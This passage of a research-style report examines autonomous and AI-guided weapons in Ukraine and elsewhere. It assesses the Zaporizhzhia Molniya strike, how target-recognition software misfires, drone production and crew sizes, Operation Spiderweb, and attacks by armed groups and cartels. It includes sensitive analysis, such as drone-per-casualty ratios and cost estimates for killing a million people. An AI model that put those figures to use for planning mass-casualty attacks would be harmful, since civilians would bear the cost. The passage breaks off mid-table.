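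Ukraine says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it has backed UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal, it also prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. That prohibition may be narrower than it sounds. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), citing defence industry sources, describes a ban on using AI in the final stage against enemy personnel. The same article mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had already found and attacked vehicles without human help. Because vehicles usually have people in them, a rule that forbids software to target soldiers but lets it target their vehicles would protect rather few soldiers.

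The policy also seems to be loosening. Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing more flexible rules with defence companies. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* reports a July 2026 interview in which Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukraine's forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. He also argued that machines should do the fighting whenever possible.

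Kokhanovskyy says the company ran the test only once because of the restrictions. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded instead that the test must have shown that drones work better with people in the loop. Both could be true. Ten drones caused two deaths, a modest result for a weapon whose maker says "we know everything will be dead". That rate of one in five falls between the one in two that Anthony Aguirre assumed for a massacre and the pessimistic one in a hundred. At $500 a drone, doubled for delivery as Aguirre does, a million deaths would cost $5 billion. That figure is unreliable because it comes from a single test that the manufacturer chose to talk about.

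### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone called a Molniya ("lightning") flew at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), it hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering fragments. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

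Seven weeks later, on 24 August, the New York Times reported that software had been steering the drone. Its account relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others that had struck the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives their reasons. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the wrecks, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is made by the American company Nvidia for robots and machine vision.

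They could also read the data on it because the memory was not encrypted. The memory held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. It also held code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

The computer alone is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, since a drone could use one just for navigation, or for terminal guidance, in which software follows a target that a person has already picked. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile that August. The missing antennas are stronger evidence, because without one no operator could have chosen a tank or called off the attack in the last seconds. But a drone with no antenna might be flying to a fixed point on a map. The target code makes that explanation unlikely, at least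 for the drones whose memory investigators read.

It is less clear which drones those were. Meduza attributes the unencrypted memory to the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), based on a Norwegian agency report, refers to drones that had failed to explode. The New York Times photographed modules from two drones, but Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. The evidence that this type of drone selects its own targets is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that the one that struck Zaporizhzhia did so depends more on trusting the investigators.

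Almost everything known about the attack comes from Ukrainians or from reporters to whom they showed the wreckage, and Ukraine gains from publicity about Russian killer robots. Meduza's account includes no Russian response. Unlike the Libyan case, however, this one has some outside support. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It said it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with them.

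Investigators think that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software looked for something it had been trained to attack, such as a propane tank, and steered towards it. Many headlines called this "fully autonomous", which is true of the last part of the flight. Whether the Molniya is an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the propane tank, software selected it, but if it was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where on the site to hit. The Pentagon's phrase "specific target groups" is similarly ambiguous when applied to scattered armoured tanks.

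On either reading, the three people died because they were close to a wall that the drone hit when it failed to get round a building on the way to its target. The software did not select them. A pilot might have avoided the wall, or might have hit the tanks and killed more people. Whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city had already accepted that bystanders could die, and the choice of which tank to hit added little to that decision.

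*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system had killed civilians. Both claims are sensibly narrower than "the first autonomous killing". Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, warned that in a few years "we will live like in the movie 'Terminator'", according to dev.ua.

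### How software picks a target, and why it gets it wrong

Developers train recognition software on a large collection of pictures in which people have marked the relevant objects. The program predicts what each picture contains, and a training procedure adjusts the program whenever its prediction differs from the mark. After enough rounds, most of its predictions are right, and it can detect the patterns of edges, curves and shading that tend to go with the label "propane tank". It has no information about what propane is or whether the tank belongs to an army or a hospital.

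In flight, the program scans the camera's images as they arrive, marks regions that might match one of its labels, and scores each one, perhaps 0.9 for a strong match and 0.3 for a doubtful one. People have decided in advance which labels count as targets and the minimum score required. Once a region has a target label and a high enough score, the steering software follows it until impact. The target labels and minimum score are, in effect, what the Red Cross calls the weapon's "target profile".

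A lower required score makes the drone attack more things that are not targets, while a higher one makes it fly past more real targets and may leave it out of power before it has attacked anything. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but whoever sets the score still has to accept more of one to get less of the other.

The most obvious cause of mistakes is that different things can look alike. A water tank can have the same outline as a propane tank, and from above a man carrying a pipe looks much like a man carrying a rifle. Decoys exploit this weakness. They only have to match the patterns the software relies on, so they may work even if they would not fool a person for long. Rain, fog, smoke and low sun remove or distort those patterns, so the software may give a real target a low score or a shadow a high one.

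Unfamiliar scenes cause errors that are harder to predict. A program trained on pictures of summer fields may do well in all its makers' tests, because they also use summer fields, but do badly over a snow-covered town. It will usually still produce a score, and the score may be high. Kallenborn told The Verge that such systems are "highly brittle", and cited a study in which changing one pixel was enough to radically change the output of image-recognition software. Kallenborn said it was an open question how often this happens in real use, but UNIDIR expected drones in a setting as messy as the Libyan retreat to fail constantly.

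The damage that a given error rate does also depends on where commanders send the weapon. Suppose a program correctly labels 95 percent of soldiers but also mislabels 2 percent of civilians as soldiers. Over a trench with 100 soldiers and no civilians, everyone it attacks would be a soldier. Over a town with 20 soldiers and 5,000 civilians, the same program would pick out 19 soldiers and 100 civilians, so about five out of six of its targets would be civilians. A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of where the tests took place.

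Armies used to manage this risk by keeping such weapons away from people. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the Red Cross said that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, under close supervision and in areas without civilians. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia attack met none of those conditions except perhaps the time limit. A drone that cannot get around a building is highly imperfect, which fits UNIDIR's 2021 prediction that the first users would be those willing to accept such weapons, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing them.

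### From ten drones to a million

The Zaporizhzhia wreckage is good evidence that working attack drones already carry software that can choose a target without an operator, and that this software runs on a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The Chasiv Yar test, if it happened as described, shows that Ukraine had a cruder version about two years earlier. Neither case involved anything like general AI, so the claim about narrow machines is right that people can already let them choose victims.

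These reports describe far fewer drones than killing on a catastrophic scale would require. Kokhanovskyy described ten drones, and the Ukrainian investigators described a group of about six, though Russia launched its drones at the city in waves. Killing a million people would take two million drones, even on Aguirre's generous assumptions. Meduza reports that both armies had previously used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance. In August 2025 the Snake Island Institute likewise judged that Russian and Ukrainian systems were still mainly controlled by operators, despite developers' claims about swarms and full autonomy. Price may be part of the reason, since a computer costing a few hundred dollars adds a lot to the cost of a $500 drone.

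The reports also give little evidence about how few people such an attack needs. The ten drones in the Chasiv Yar test would otherwise have needed at most ten pilots for a few minutes. In both Ukrainian cases, the more useful gain was that the drones had no radio link for the enemy to jam. That would also help a larger attack, but it does not show that a small group could produce, store and launch enough drones for one.

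There have probably been more autonomous killings than these. Drones without a link leave no operator logs or video, according to Small Wars Journal, and those that explode destroy most of their own hardware. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and their memory was not encrypted. A few such deaths could easily go unnoticed among the thousands caused by piloted drones and artillery. People would notice a massacre from the number of bodies, even if nobody could prove how the drones had chosen their victims.

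## How few people can run a drone army? Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine and Russia now launch millions of drones, and the number of people this takes is the best available evidence on whether a small group could do the same. A single attack with a small explosive drone takes about five people. Sustaining such attacks along a whole front takes thousands, and many more people build the drones, find targets and respond when the enemy jams the radio link. Software has started to reduce the size of the crews, but it has reduced the number of people needed for this supporting work much less.

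### Ten million drones a year

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned to make 7 million in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million a year and announced a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*).

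The most common type is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap machine that usually carries an explosive. Its pilot steers by the view from its camera. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated in November that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026 (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, 2026). The estimate excludes bombers, winged drones and interceptors.

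None of these numbers comes from an audit, and they don't all count the same thing. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes a ministry press release about deliveries to the army rather than production. Deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which would be a rise of about 270 percent, not 370.

Most figures for Russia's drones come from Ukraine. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, has repeated a Ukrainian forecast that Russia will use about 10 million drones of all kinds in 2026 and 20 million in 2027 (Билык, 2026, *20 миллионов дронов*). Russia's own statistics agency confirms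 that production is growing, having recorded a 117 percent rise in April 2026 compared with a year earlier (Ukrainian News, 2026, citing Bloomberg).

Even if these figures are somewhat inflated, either country could now make two million drones within a few months, which is the number Anthony Aguirre estimates it would take to kill a million people. Most countries could not. The United States, for example, makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to Euromaidan Press.

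### How many casualties drones cause

Ukrainian drone units carried out more than a million verified strikes between the start of 2026 and mid-July, killing or seriously wounding about 193,500 Russian soldiers, according to *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). Monthly strikes nearly doubled, from about 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June.

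"Verified" means that the Ukrainian military has checked the strike, largely by reviewing drone video, as Army Technology describes. No outside body checks the totals. Units earn points for each confirmed strike and can exchange them for drones, ground robots and jamming equipment, which gives crews good reason to film everything but also to claim as much as they can.

The usual estimate is that drones cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties. Latvian intelligence gave that range for both armies in January 2026, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). *Game of drones* (2025), a study from the Warsaw think tank OSW, gave the same range for Russian losses. These estimates may not be independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Gigafact (2026), a fact-checking project, traced the 70 percent figure that circulated in 2025 mainly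 to statements by Ukrainian officials, and found figures of 70 to 90 percent in reports from 2026.

The 90 percent figure also changes meaning as people repeat it. The ministry uses it for the share of *strikes on targets*, which include motorcycles, radar equipment and other drones, so it is a poor measure of the share of casualties. *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far* (Oliynyk, 2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, as saying in June that drones accounted for over 90 percent of enemy *losses*.

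Counting from video probably also inflates the drones' share. Attack drones carry cameras and artillery shells don't, so the method will miss more of the soldiers killed by shells. About three-quarters is a reasonable guess.

### Most drones fail

OSW estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, mostly because of armour and jamming. It also cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of both sides' drones in 2024, and a claim that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. These percentages must be shares of different totals, because if jamming stops 75 percent of drones, at most 25 percent can hit anything. The 70 percent may cover only drones that got close to a target.

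Long-range drones do worse against good defences. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 at a well-defended site, about ten usually arrive, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which summarises research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Each drone costs $20,000 to $80,000.

The totals allow a rough check. Ukrainian drones hit nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones now account for over 80% of all strikes on enemy targets* (2026). Ukraine made at least 4 million drones that year, or about five for every hit. At an annual rate of 7 to 10 million, it would have made 3.8 to 5.4 million drones in the first six and a half months of 2026. With a million hits in that period, the ratio is again four or five drones per hit.

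The same calculation gives 20 to 28 drones for each Russian soldier killed or seriously wounded. This ratio is crude because some drones only observe, some fly many times and some are still in warehouses, but it is a better basis for estimating the cost of mass killing than an invented success rate. At $500 a drone, plus another $500 for delivery, a million casualties would cost $20 billion to $28 billion. A million deaths would cost more, since the ratio counts many soldiers who survived.

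Civilians would be easier to hit, so an attack on them could take fewer drones. Still, the war's rate is far below the one in two that Aguirre assumed.

### The people behind one attack

Crews differ from unit to unit, but an ordinary FPV attack involves five jobs:

1. An **observer**, usually with a separate reconnaissance drone, finds a target and reports its position. Firsov describes command posts where a brigade or battalion commander watches the movement of troops on screens.
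2. A **supplier** brings drones, batteries and ammunition to the crew, often along a road that enemy drones are watching.
3. A **technician** checks the drone and prepares it for launch.
4. The **pilot**, wearing video goggles, flies it. The pilot sees only what is in front of the camera.
5. A **navigator** sits nearby with a map and the observer's video, and tells the pilot where to go.

The observer then watches and records the impact. Four or five people per attack is an approximation, because one person may do two of the jobs and the supplier and observer may serve several crews. It also leaves out the commander who decides whether the target is worth a drone.

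The Kyiv Independent reports that drone units are a small fraction of Ukraine's armed forces but account for a significant share of Russian casualties. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces, says his own brigade is responsible for about a sixth of Russian losses. He is not a neutral source, but even a much smaller share would be remarkable for one brigade in an army of hundreds of thousands.

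Drones also reduce the number of soldiers needed for defence. According to Ukrainian military sources cited by OSW, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that previously needed dozens of soldiers in trenches. This several-fold reduction is large for an army short of recruits, but far short of a thousandfold one. If a dozen operators covered four kilometres, the 1,200-kilometre front would need 3,600 on duty at once, plus others to relieve them.

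### What terminal guidance changes

OSW describes terminal guidance systems that take over from the pilot and steer the drone for the final few hundred metres. Jamming often cuts the radio link over that distance, so the pilot loses the video feed just before impact.

The pilot still has to find the target and get the drone near it, so the crew is no smaller, but the army needs fewer crews because each target takes fewer attempts. If a crew used to use eight drones on a target and now uses two, it can attack four times as many targets, and the army needs a quarter as many crews for the same result.

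Published estimates of the improvement are close to that. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), the think-tank researcher Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. Bondar is an independent researcher, but the numbers don't come from a controlled trial. Those who make or use the systems are best placed to supply such numbers. Crews may also save the better drones for good targets and skilled pilots.

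Soldiers have been enthusiastic too. In March 2026, members of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said they used Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. They said the drones can recognise a target, lock on and fly to it with or without a pilot. This is the brigade's own account, and it gives no hit rate.

OSW was more sceptical in October 2025. It judged that the technology needed more work before armies could use it widely, because the drones' video was often too poor for the software to identify a target, and the software could not reliably steer a drone to a weak point on a tank.

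The totals support the same conclusion. Ukraine's hits per drone barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but they should have risen sharply if most drones had terminal guidance and it quadrupled the hit rate. Perhaps few drones had the software, Russian defences improved at the same time, or the gain was smaller in ordinary use than in the best units.

Russia found another way around jamming that needs no AI. Its fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable back to the pilot, who gets a clear picture all the way to the target. The method dates from the mid-20th century, when Soviet designers used a wire to guide anti-tank missiles. OSW says that Russia used the drones in large numbers from early 2025 and that they gave it a key advantage in pushing Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region. They cost more and carry less explosive, but a person controls every attack. An army with enough pilots could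 therefore counter jamming with either cables or autonomy, and autonomy was not obviously the better choice.

### One operator, several drones

Larger savings would come from letting one person direct many drones. The clearest figures come from a Ukrainian unit that uses software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. The unit told the Wall Street Journal that it had used the software more than a hundred times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers (*AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, 2025). People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. The operation took three people instead of nine.

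A cut of two-thirds is a big gain, if the unit's account is right. But three people for three drones is still one person per drone, far from the single commander with a million drones in Stuart Russell's argument. The savings may grow with larger swarms, because one planner can plan for thirty drones almost as easily as for three, or they may shrink, because someone has to carry, charge and launch each drone.

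Reports of much larger swarms usually describe drones that don't coordinate. Tyler Jackson, a US Air Force officer writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that Russia's so-called swarms are many attack drones sent at one target. They can overwhelm a defence, but attacking this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people needed to prepare and launch them.

Software that searches for targets without a pilot, as in the reported Chasiv Yar test, would reduce the crew further. The pilot and navigator would no longer be needed during the flight, and the observer would only have to point out an area. The supplier and technician would have as much work as before.

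### Ground robots in assaults

Ground robots in Ukraine are mostly small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, RUSI, 2025) describes their growing use for resupply. The robots take over the most dangerous part of resupply work. *Russia to Produce 7 Million FPV Drones in 2026*, a post on MiGFlug's company blog and so a weak source, reports more than 22,000 Ukrainian robotic missions in three months.

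Some units have also used ground robots to attack. In December 2024 the Khartiia brigade said it had assaulted Russian positions north of Kharkiv with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and drones with no Ukrainian infantry present. Both accounts came from the brigades themselves.

These robots had remote operators, so the attacks moved soldiers out of danger more than they reduced the number needed. An assault with dozens of machines may well have needed more people than the infantry attack it replaced. Robots that can take a trench still can't do much with it afterwards. Firsov says only infantry can seize territory, which is why Russia keeps sending soldiers forward, now in groups of two to four instead of thirty to fifty.

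### The labour that remains

A drone army needs people to build its drones. If assembling one took two hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten million drones would take 20 million hours, or the full-time work of about 11,000 people for a year. That doesn't include the workers who make the motors, batteries, cameras, chips and explosives.

Many of those workers are in China. OSW found that 98 percent of the lightest drones Ukraine imported in 2024, nearly 600,000, were Chinese, as was about 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable on the market. Ukrainian factories also rely on Chinese parts. Beijing could in theory cripple the industry, but OSW doubts that restrictions on Ukraine alone would achieve much, because so many parts arrive through other countries, especially Poland. This helps Ukraine, but it also suggests that export controls would be hard to enforce against a determined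 buyer with harmful aims.

Money also limits who can run a drone army. In the first half of 2026, Ukraine's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*), nearly four times the Islamic State's estimated budget for all of 2015.

Finding targets also takes people. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes many Russian reconnaissance staff with long experience of locating small, moving targets. Its central argument is that drones are one part of a larger system that also includes more accurate artillery and air-launched weapons. The system also depends on infrastructure. Russia extended the range of its drones in early 2026 by fitting them with Starlink terminals, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify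 The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Starlink is an American company's satellite network, so Russian crews were relying on equipment they did not control.

Much of the work has to be redone whenever Russia adapts. Russian vehicles and positions now have nets, extra armour and short-range jammers, as RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* describes. According to Syrskyi, Russia is adding four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries just to counter Ukrainian attack drones. Ukrainian engineers have to respond to each change, and pilots have to learn the new equipment. Ukraine's specialised drone forces use more than 250 different models, by OSW's count, so they have to stock many different spare parts.

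Both armies also hunt the crews. Watling says the Russians systematically try to find and kill Ukrainian pilots, or at least to drive them back so that their drones cover less ground. A drone force therefore needs troops to protect its pilots and replacements for the pilots it loses. Watling thinks Ukraine has relied on drones partly to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and that this has left its defences brittle, because small groups of Russians can slip through a thinly held line and threaten the crews behind it.

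### Few operators or few people

Using ten million drones in a year means launching about 27,000 a day. If each crew launched ten a day, that would take roughly 2,700 crews, or about 11,000 people with four to a crew. If software cut the crews by two-thirds everywhere, as Swarmer's reportedly did for one unit, nearly 4,000 people would remain. MiGFlug reports that Ukraine is recruiting 15,000 more drone pilots, which suggests that its army doesn't expect software to replace them soon.

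A small group could not run a drone army like those in the war in Ukraine, even counting only the people at the controls. The total is several times larger when it includes the people who work in factories, supply lines and intelligence.

But much of this labour is needed because the enemy fights back. Unarmed people don't jam radio links, hunt pilots or armour their cars. Someone who wanted to kill civilians, as Russian drone crews already do near the front, would not need most of the reconnaissance staff and engineers, or troops to guard the crews. The Ukrainian numbers are therefore an upper estimate, perhaps a very high one, of the labour needed for a massacre. They are a better guide to the labour needed to attack a country that can defend itself. An attempt to kill a million people in several regions would probably become that kind of attack after the first day.

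If the drones already exist, the number of people who would have to agree to misuse them depends on who controls the stockpile. Ukraine's stockpile is scattered: OSW counted more than 60 drone formations in the army, many volunteers assemble drones in home workshops, and brigades can order FPV drones directly from manufacturers. Anyone who wanted to turn this force against the public would have to win over many commanders or stop them from interfering.

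Other armies are copying Ukraine's model, but not its dispersal of drone efforts. The Pentagon plans to bring the American military's separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The timetable is set in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The US Army is also setting up its own command, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

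Despite its name, the Autonomous Warfare Command will cover unmanned systems in general, and the memo doesn't say that its weapons will choose their own targets. The memo tells the armed services to create career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need a lot of specialists. The plan would change who commands them. The new headquarters is seeking some of the powers of a separate armed service, including control over what it buys. Creating it requires legislation, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

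## Drone attacks by small teams and armed groups

Small groups lack the factories, recruits and national budget that the drone forces in Ukraine rely on, but they can choose when to attack and target people who aren't expecting it. The best-known surprise attack with small drones hit Russian air bases in 2025. It used 117 drones and took a state intelligence service 18 months to prepare. The deadliest drone attacks attributed to armed groups have killed roughly a hundred people each.

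### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked long-range bombers at Russian bases as far away as the Arctic and Siberia. FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia struck four airfields almost simultaneously. The SBU said on its website that it had used 117 drones, destroyed 41 aircraft and caused more than $7 billion of damage (*June 1, 2025*). Its head, Vasyl Malyuk, said only that the attack had damaged 41 aircraft (Vialko, *Operation Spiderweb*).

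Satellite images support a much lower number. The defence publisher Janes compared drone footage with images from before and after the attack and concluded, in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), that the drones had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed 10 or 11, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* (2025). Small holes in a fuselage may not show up in satellite images, so the number of damaged aircraft could be higher. A burnt-out bomber is much easier to see, so a count of 41 destroyed aircraft is not credible.

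A dozen bombers is still a remarkable result for drones that cost less than $1,000 each. Three months later, The Insider's *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025) estimated that Russia had lost the use of 12 to 14 bombers, at least temporarily, or about 20 percent of those ready for combat. Seven of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95s, which Russia has not built since the early 1990s. But the attack did not weaken Russia's bombing campaign against Ukraine, which grew from about 90 drones and missiles a day in January 2025 to about 140 a day in August. Russia moved many of its bombers to the Far East to prevent a similar attack.

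If Janes' doubtful cases all count as hits, the SBU used about five drones for each aircraft it hit. Ukrainian crews need about as many per hit at the front, where targets move and the enemy jams the radio link. Parked bombers at bases that expected no attack should have been easier to hit. Several drones may have targeted the same bomber, which would partly explain the low success rate, but the operation gives little support to the idea that surprise alone could raise the rate to Anthony Aguirre's one in two.

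Software assisted the pilots. Janes inferred from the footage that the drones could fly planned routes by themselves, and that distant pilots probably took over near the targets. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and carried on "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route", then exploded on reaching a designated target. People had picked those targets in advance, so by the usual definitions these were not autonomous weapons. The SBU hasn't said how many drones switched to AI guidance, so the software could have guided the strikes on one of the destroyed aircraft or on most of them.

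### What the operation took from a state

A private group could buy 117 drones. It would have far more trouble with everything else.

President Zelensky ordered the operation and Malyuk ran it. By Malyuk's count, it took one year, six months and nine days. During that time, no police force was looking for the people building the drones in Ukraine, whereas a terrorist cell would have had to hide from both its own government and its target's. The SBU also had pilots with years of wartime practice. According to Hromadske, Zelensky publicly confirmed that the SBU had got its organisers out of Russia safely.

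The operation also survived the loss of a truck. A fifth base, Ukrainka, escaped attack because the truck carrying the drones caught fire and exploded on the way. The same accident would probably have ended a cell's whole plot.

The SBU has not published the number of people involved. If each drone had its own pilot, there were 117 pilots, plus builders and drivers. But Malyuk said that most participants did not know the operation's full scale or purpose, and that the pilots received specific targets with little other information. So the number of people who have to agree to an attack can be much smaller than the number who work on it, and a large workforce does not guarantee a whistleblower. Employees of a stranger who wanted 117 armed drones would, however, have more reason to ask questions than the SBU's workers, who knew that they were helping their country in a war.

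### Armed groups in Syria and Sudan

In January 2018, drones attacked two Russian bases in western Syria, the Khmeimim air base and the naval facility at Tartus. Russia's defence ministry counted thirteen drones, ten at the air base and three at Tartus, though some accounts mention only the ten. The ministry said its forces shot down seven and took control of the other six, and it reported no casualties. Most of the public detail comes from the ministry, which had an interest in reporting a perfect defence.

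According to the ministry, the drones flew to coordinates programmed in advance. That would mean they did not coordinate with one another as a swarm does, though news reports often called the attack a swarm. Moscow argued that the attackers must have had help from a technologically advanced state. The Pentagon replied that anyone could get the technology on the open market, and later events have supported its position more than Moscow's.

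In the next large attack in Syria, on 5 October 2023, drones bombed a crowded graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, minutes after the defence minister had left (Reuters, 2023). Syria's health ministry counted 89 dead, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group based in Britain, counted at least 123, including parents of the graduates (Middle East Eye, 2023). The government blamed "terrorist" groups without naming one, and nobody immediately claimed responsibility. An armed group was most likely responsible, but the public evidence is limited.

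The other candidate for the deadliest drone attack by a non-state group took place on 4 December 2025 in Kalogi, a town in Sudan. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 114 dead, 63 of them children. According to Associated Press' *WHO says 114 people were killed, including 63 children* (2025), that toll covers three strikes: one on a kindergarten, one on paramedics moving the survivors and one on a hospital. The Citizen reported that Sudan's foreign ministry blamed the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force at war with the army.

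The Homs attack was deadlier than the Kalogi attack by the Observatory's count of deaths in Homs, but not by the Syrian ministry's. Nobody seems to keep an official ranking. The RSF is also a poor example of a small group, because it holds large parts of Sudan and fights the national army on roughly equal terms.

States have not done much more damage with a single attack of this kind. In October 2026 a Sudanese army drone attack on a market in Nyala killed more than 100 people, according to a Sudanese rights group cited in the Associated Press's *More than 100 people killed in Sudanese army drone attack on market* (2026). The attacks on the ceremony, the kindergarten and the market all hit places where many people were close together. The death tolls probably depended more on the size of the crowd than on who sent the drones, and people stop gathering in crowds once attacks become frequent.

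Frequent attacks can still kill many people in total. Drone attacks by both sides in Sudan's war killed more than 1,000 civilians in the first five months of 2026, according to the UN's human rights chief (Magdy (2026), in *Drone strikes have killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan this year*). At that rate, drones would take about 400 years to kill a million people.

The intensity of the RSF's campaign has also depended on politics. Residents of towns in North Kordofan described a new wave of attacks in September, after several weeks in which the RSF seemed to have held back under international pressure (The Straits Times' *Sudan's RSF steps up deadly drone attacks on frontline cities* (2026)). A group that wants to govern and needs foreign support to do so could lose that support by committing a massacre.

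### Mexico's cartels

Mexico's drug cartels attack far more often but kill far fewer people each time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first six months of 2023.

Newer figures are much lower. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found 221 armed drone incidents in Mexico from 2021 to 2025. The earlier series has 600 in half that time, so the two can't be counting the same thing. The Nebraska count uses a database of publicly reported events, so it probably misses many attacks in villages that journalists cannot safely visit. The earlier series may partly reflect officials learning to record drone attacks. The rise after 2020 looks real, but it is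 not a sound basis for extrapolation.

The Nebraska count has the advantage of including deaths. Only 27 of the 221 attacks killed anyone, and they killed 77 people over five years in a country with tens of thousands of murders a year.

Håvard Haugstvedt studied 44 attacks between 2017 and 2024 and concluded that cartels use drones mainly to coerce people, according to *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In March 2024, the cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana carried out 15 attacks in 72 hours, apparently to frighten civilians into leaving their homes. This is closer to subjugating a few towns than to mass killing. Cartels don't need drones that select their own targets if they can empty a village with a few explosives.

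The Nebraska researchers found that cartel drone attacks on police and soldiers also seemed to be increasing, though these were still less common than attacks on civilians, community defence forces and rivals. In August 2024 Mexico's army acknowledged for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers, according to KEDT (2026).

Of the 221 incidents, 136 could not be linked to a named group. This makes such attacks harder to deter, because a government can't punish an attacker it hasn't identified.

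### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use the Mexican figures in an argument about terrorism. Their paper, from August 2026, asks whether wars other than those between great powers make catastrophic risks worse as AI improves. For terrorism, they use a standard formula:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often groups try to carry out a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm done when it does. The paper considers three ways war and AI could raise these quantities. Fighters could bring skills home from a war, AI could help people plan attacks, and AI could help separate groups work together. The table gives the paper's judgement of whether each quantity will rise, first in the near term and then as AI advances.

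| Route | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
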